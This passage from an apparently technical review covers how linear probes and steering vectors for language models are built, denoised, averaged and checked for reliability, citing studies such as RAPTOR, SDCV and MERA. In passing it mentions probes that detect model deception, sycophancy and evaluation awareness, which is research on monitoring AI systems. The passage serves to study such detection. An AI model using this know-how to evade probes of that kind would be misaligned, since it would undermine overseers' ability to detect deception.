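Ridge regularisation has a similar effect on logistic regression. The probe minimises

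average loss + (γ/2)|w|²,

where the loss measures how badly the probe's probabilities fit the labels, and γ is the strength of the penalty. If γ is too small, the probe fits noise. If it is too large, the probe ignores how the dimensions vary together and can no longer cancel irrelevant variation.

To choose γ in their method, RAPTOR, Gao and colleagues put all dimensions on the same scale, fit a probe at each candidate value, and keep the value with the highest accuracy on validation data. They then refit the probe on the training and validation data together and convert its weights back to the original scale. They tested the method on six models and six datasets, including ones for sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech.

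| Method | Average accuracy at the best layer | Typical cosine between refits |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace, which models a distribution of probe directions | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression with an untuned penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 0.99 |

The cosines between refits are too high for every method because the refits shared most of their examples. If the probes behaved like mean differences, a cosine of 0.90 between refits would correspond to about 0.75 with the direction that unlimited examples would give, and 0.99 would correspond to about 0.98. Tuning the penalty improved both accuracy and stability, but the mean difference was still the most stable method, though also the least accurate.

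There is less evidence on steering. RAPTOR's vectors always moved the probe's own score to its target, but any vector with a positive component along w can do that. In a better test, Gao and colleagues steered a model's responses to 100 neutral movie-review prompts, three times each, and had a language model grade the results from 1 to 10. The intended sentiment scored 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with Gaussian Concept Subspace and 2.88 with RAPTOR, and text quality was about the same for both methods. The more accurate probe also steered better, but the test covered one concept and counted only the 160 of 300 cases that were valid under every condition. It also left out the mean difference, which usually steers better than the best detector.

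Limiting a probe to a few directions, as in the work by Wang and Zhang described in the third section, also reduces sampling error. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) takes such directions from a model's activations while it plays harmless and harmful personas. Deception and sycophancy probes that used only the leading directions generalised better to other datasets than probes on the raw activations, but this result concerns detection only.

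### Removing irrelevant features

A mean difference can also reflect differences in topic and style. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses activations on the question alone to estimate which directions encode the question, then removes those directions from the steering vector. According to the paper, this weakens the vector if the intended behaviour overlaps with the removed directions.

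*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SDCV, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, the network from the third section that rewrites an activation as a long list of features. SDCV selects the features whose average activity differs most between the two classes relative to their variance within each class. It multiplies the activity of these features by a factor m, converts the list back into an activation, and adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It then estimates the concept direction by computing a mean difference or training a probe on the altered activations.

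For the mean difference, we can work out the result exactly. The conversion back is a weighted sum of feature vectors, so the new direction is

Δ + (m − 1)Δ_S,

where Δ_S is the part of the mean difference that the selected features carry. If that part has length 1 and the rest has length 3 at right angles to it, the original direction is 72 degrees from Δ_S. With m = 10, the angle falls to 17 degrees. This helps if the selected features represent the concept. But the method selects features because they separate the training classes, so it would amplify a multiple-choice layout that occurs in only one class.

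Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts for each. They measured how much steering increased the share of outputs showing the intended behaviour. Averaged over the concepts, SDCV raised this increase from 10 to 19 percentage points for the probe and from 19 to 26 for the mean difference. It improved all 12 combinations of concept and method, by 2 to 16 points. The ordinary mean difference steered about as well as the denoised probe.

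These gains are uncertain. With 50 prompts, each one counts for 2 points, and a success rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The researchers also tried up to 35 combinations of m and the number of selected features, so if they chose among these on the test prompts, part of the gain is luck. A further experiment does support their explanation, since amplifying features outside the selected set usually made steering worse, though not always.

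Zhao and colleagues report steering results but not probe accuracy, and other studies give little reason to expect better detection. Sparse-autoencoder features didn't help probes cope with wrong labels (see the third section). Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (*To Steer or Not to Steer?*, 2025) likewise found no sign that such features improved probes that predict a model's errors.

A mean difference may also combine several concepts that an operator would rather control separately. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) matched each positive activation with the most similar negative one and took the difference. A sparse autoencoder with only 16 features was trained on these differences, and each feature gave a candidate steering vector. Language models then described what each vector did and filtered out the irrelevant and redundant ones. With medical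 and general text, for example, this method produced separate vectors for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

To measure consistency, they steered responses to 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each, and compared the names. The names were more similar on average for the separate vectors than for the mean difference in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In one of the seven, average similarity was 0.46 for the separate vectors and 0.18 for the mean difference. In the eighth, the mean difference already had a narrow effect. Filtering accounts for some of the improvement, since it also made randomly chosen activation differences more consistent.

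Hiramatsu and colleagues also found that some mean differences contained a component that worked against the intended effect. Removing it strengthened steering at the earlier of the two layers they tested in each model, but had much less effect at the later one. They didn't measure detection.

### Averaging over prompts

More examples from the same prompts can't correct a direction that depends on how those prompts are worded. Suppose a researcher builds k directions from different prompts, with enough examples that sampling error is negligible, and scales them to the same length so that none dominates. *Steering by Influence* (2026) does this scaling with gradients before averaging them. We can write each direction as

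dᵢ = g + pᵢ,

where g is the part they all share and pᵢ is specific to one set of prompts. If the pᵢ are independent, average zero and have a squared length of P, the average of k directions is g plus an error with a squared length of P/k. The shared part keeps its full length, and the prompt-specific part shrinks by a factor of √k. The angle between the average and g is given by

cos²θ = |g|² / (|g|² + P/k).

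The evaluation-awareness directions in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* are a realistic example. In that paper, 27.3% of the variance was common to all prompts, so |g|² = 0.273 and P = 0.727.

| Independent pairs of prompts | Length of the prompt-specific part relative to the shared part | Cosine with the shared direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 58° |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 39° |
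| 9 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 29° |
| 36 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 15° |

The figure in the last row applies only if the 36 pairs share no texts. Noël's 36 pairs were made from just six texts of each kind, so averaging them all would leave an angle of about 33 degrees, hardly better than averaging six independent pairs.

Averaging can't remove a bias that every direction shares. If each direction is g + b + pᵢ, where b is the shared bias, the average approaches g + b as k grows. Suppose all the texts that announce a test use a multiple-choice layout, and the resulting bias b is perpendicular to g and half as long. The average then approaches a direction about 27 degrees from g. The corrections from the previous section, converting a probe's weights to a pattern and reversing a vector's sign, would also leave b in place. To remove it, the researcher has to write prompts in which the layout is equally common in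 both classes.

Averaging over prompts makes probe-based comparisons between models more reliable. For the OLMo-2 family, Noël calculates that about ten pairings would be needed to reach the conventional reliability of 0.80. The benefit for steering is less clear. Braun's vectors from different types of prompt steered about equally well, although the cosines between types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The prompt-specific parts could still make steering worse, because vectors that each stray from a common direction by a similar angle would also steer about equally well. In that case, their average should steer better at the same strength, which could be tested directly.

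### Building the direction twice

The split-half check from the third section can be extended to cover topics and wording as well as sampling error:

1. Divide the data into two sets with different examples, topics and prompt wordings.
2. Build a direction from each set, with the same method and at the same layer.
3. Compute the cosine r between the two directions.
4. Take √r as the cosine between each of them and the direction they have in common.

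If the two directions' errors are independent, r is again the product of their cosines with the common direction. If the errors are also equal in size, each cosine is √r. For example, an r of 0.36 implies cosines of 0.6, or angles of 53 degrees. If one direction is more accurate than the other, √r is the geometric mean of the two cosines. If the two directions are equally accurate, their average is more accurate than either, and its cosine with the common direction is √(2r/(1 + r)), or 0.73 in the example.

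In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They computed mean differences between pleased and annoyed messages in four models, repeatedly splitting 60 pairs of messages into halves with no topic in common. The average r was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. By the formula above, the cosine between the direction from all 60 pairs and the common direction would be 0.92 to 0.96 in English and 0.43 to 0.76 in Yoruba.

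Probes still detected sentiment better than chance in every language. In the model with the lowest r for Yoruba, the probe's accuracy was 62.5%.

A high r can mislead because √r measures agreement with whatever the two directions share, including a bias. In one model, the Yoruba directions from an early layer had an r of 0.94, but their cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997. Said and colleagues therefore rejected layers where this cosine was 0.15 or more. Shared text also inflates r. Noël's pairings had an average cosine of 0.375, but some had one of their two texts in common. From Noël's variance shares, we estimate an average of about 0.27 for pairings with no text in common.

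A low r doesn't always mean that the directions are useless, as Braun's vectors show. Their cosines may be low partly because some vectors came from the answer token and others from the token before it, where the model computes something different. Poor transfer between datasets doesn't rule out a common direction either. Ying and colleagues' probe for one kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of falsehood, but their combined probe did well on all of them.

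The estimate of r is noisy when data is scarce. For one model and language, Said and colleagues got values from −0.12 to 0.28 by changing which topics they used to choose the layer and which they used to test it. A negative r has no real square root, so the researcher can conclude only that the data shows no repeatable direction.

The same check helps when comparing directions for two different concepts. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each direction on two separate halves of the patients and measures the cosine between the two estimates. It then compares these split-half cosines with the cosine between the two concepts' directions. If the split-half cosines are 0.6 and 0.5, the expected cosine between the concepts' estimated directions would be only √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55, even if the true directions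 were identical. An observed cosine of 0.5 would then be weak evidence that the concepts differ.

### Choosing how far to push

Even an accurate direction can do harm at the wrong steering strength. To choose a single strength for all inputs, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the largest value at which the output doesn't degenerate, then searching below it for the value with the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

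Hedström and colleagues adjust the strength to each activation. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe to predict a model's error, defined as one minus the probability it gives to the correct answer. It then makes the smallest change to the activation that brings the predicted error down to a threshold t. Since moving along w changes the score fastest, the change is

((t − w·h) / |w|²)·w if w·h > t, and zero otherwise.

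If w has length 2, the predicted error is 0.8 and t is 0.3, the activation moves by 0.25 against w. Activations already below the threshold stay as they are.

A lower predicted error doesn't guarantee a better answer, so Hedström and colleagues choose t by measuring the model's actual accuracy on separate calibration data. They try K thresholds on N examples and accept one only if accuracy rises by more than

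√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)),

where δ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. If no threshold passes, they don't steer at all. With ten thresholds, 500 examples and a δ of 1%, the gain must exceed 8.7 percentage points, so the method will forgo many smaller improvements. The guarantee also seems slightly overstated. Steering can turn a right answer wrong as well as a wrong one right, and the standard bound for a change that can go both ways is twice as large.

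In tests on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, five tasks and two ways of reading the answers, MERA raised accuracy in 24 of the 60 combinations, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in 2. Its best results, on spam detection, closed 87% of the gap to perfect accuracy. On difficult exam questions, it mostly did not intervene.

With a fixed steering strength, the direction from an ordinary logistic probe raised accuracy in 19 combinations and lowered it in 25, sometimes to zero. With MERA's calibration, the same direction raised accuracy in 6 and never lowered it. Calibration prevented the damage but also removed most of the gains, including one that had closed 88% of the gap. At a fixed strength, MERA's own error probe had little effect in most combinations, so MERA's large gains came from better control of the strength, not better detection. Steering at every layer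 and token may also have contributed.
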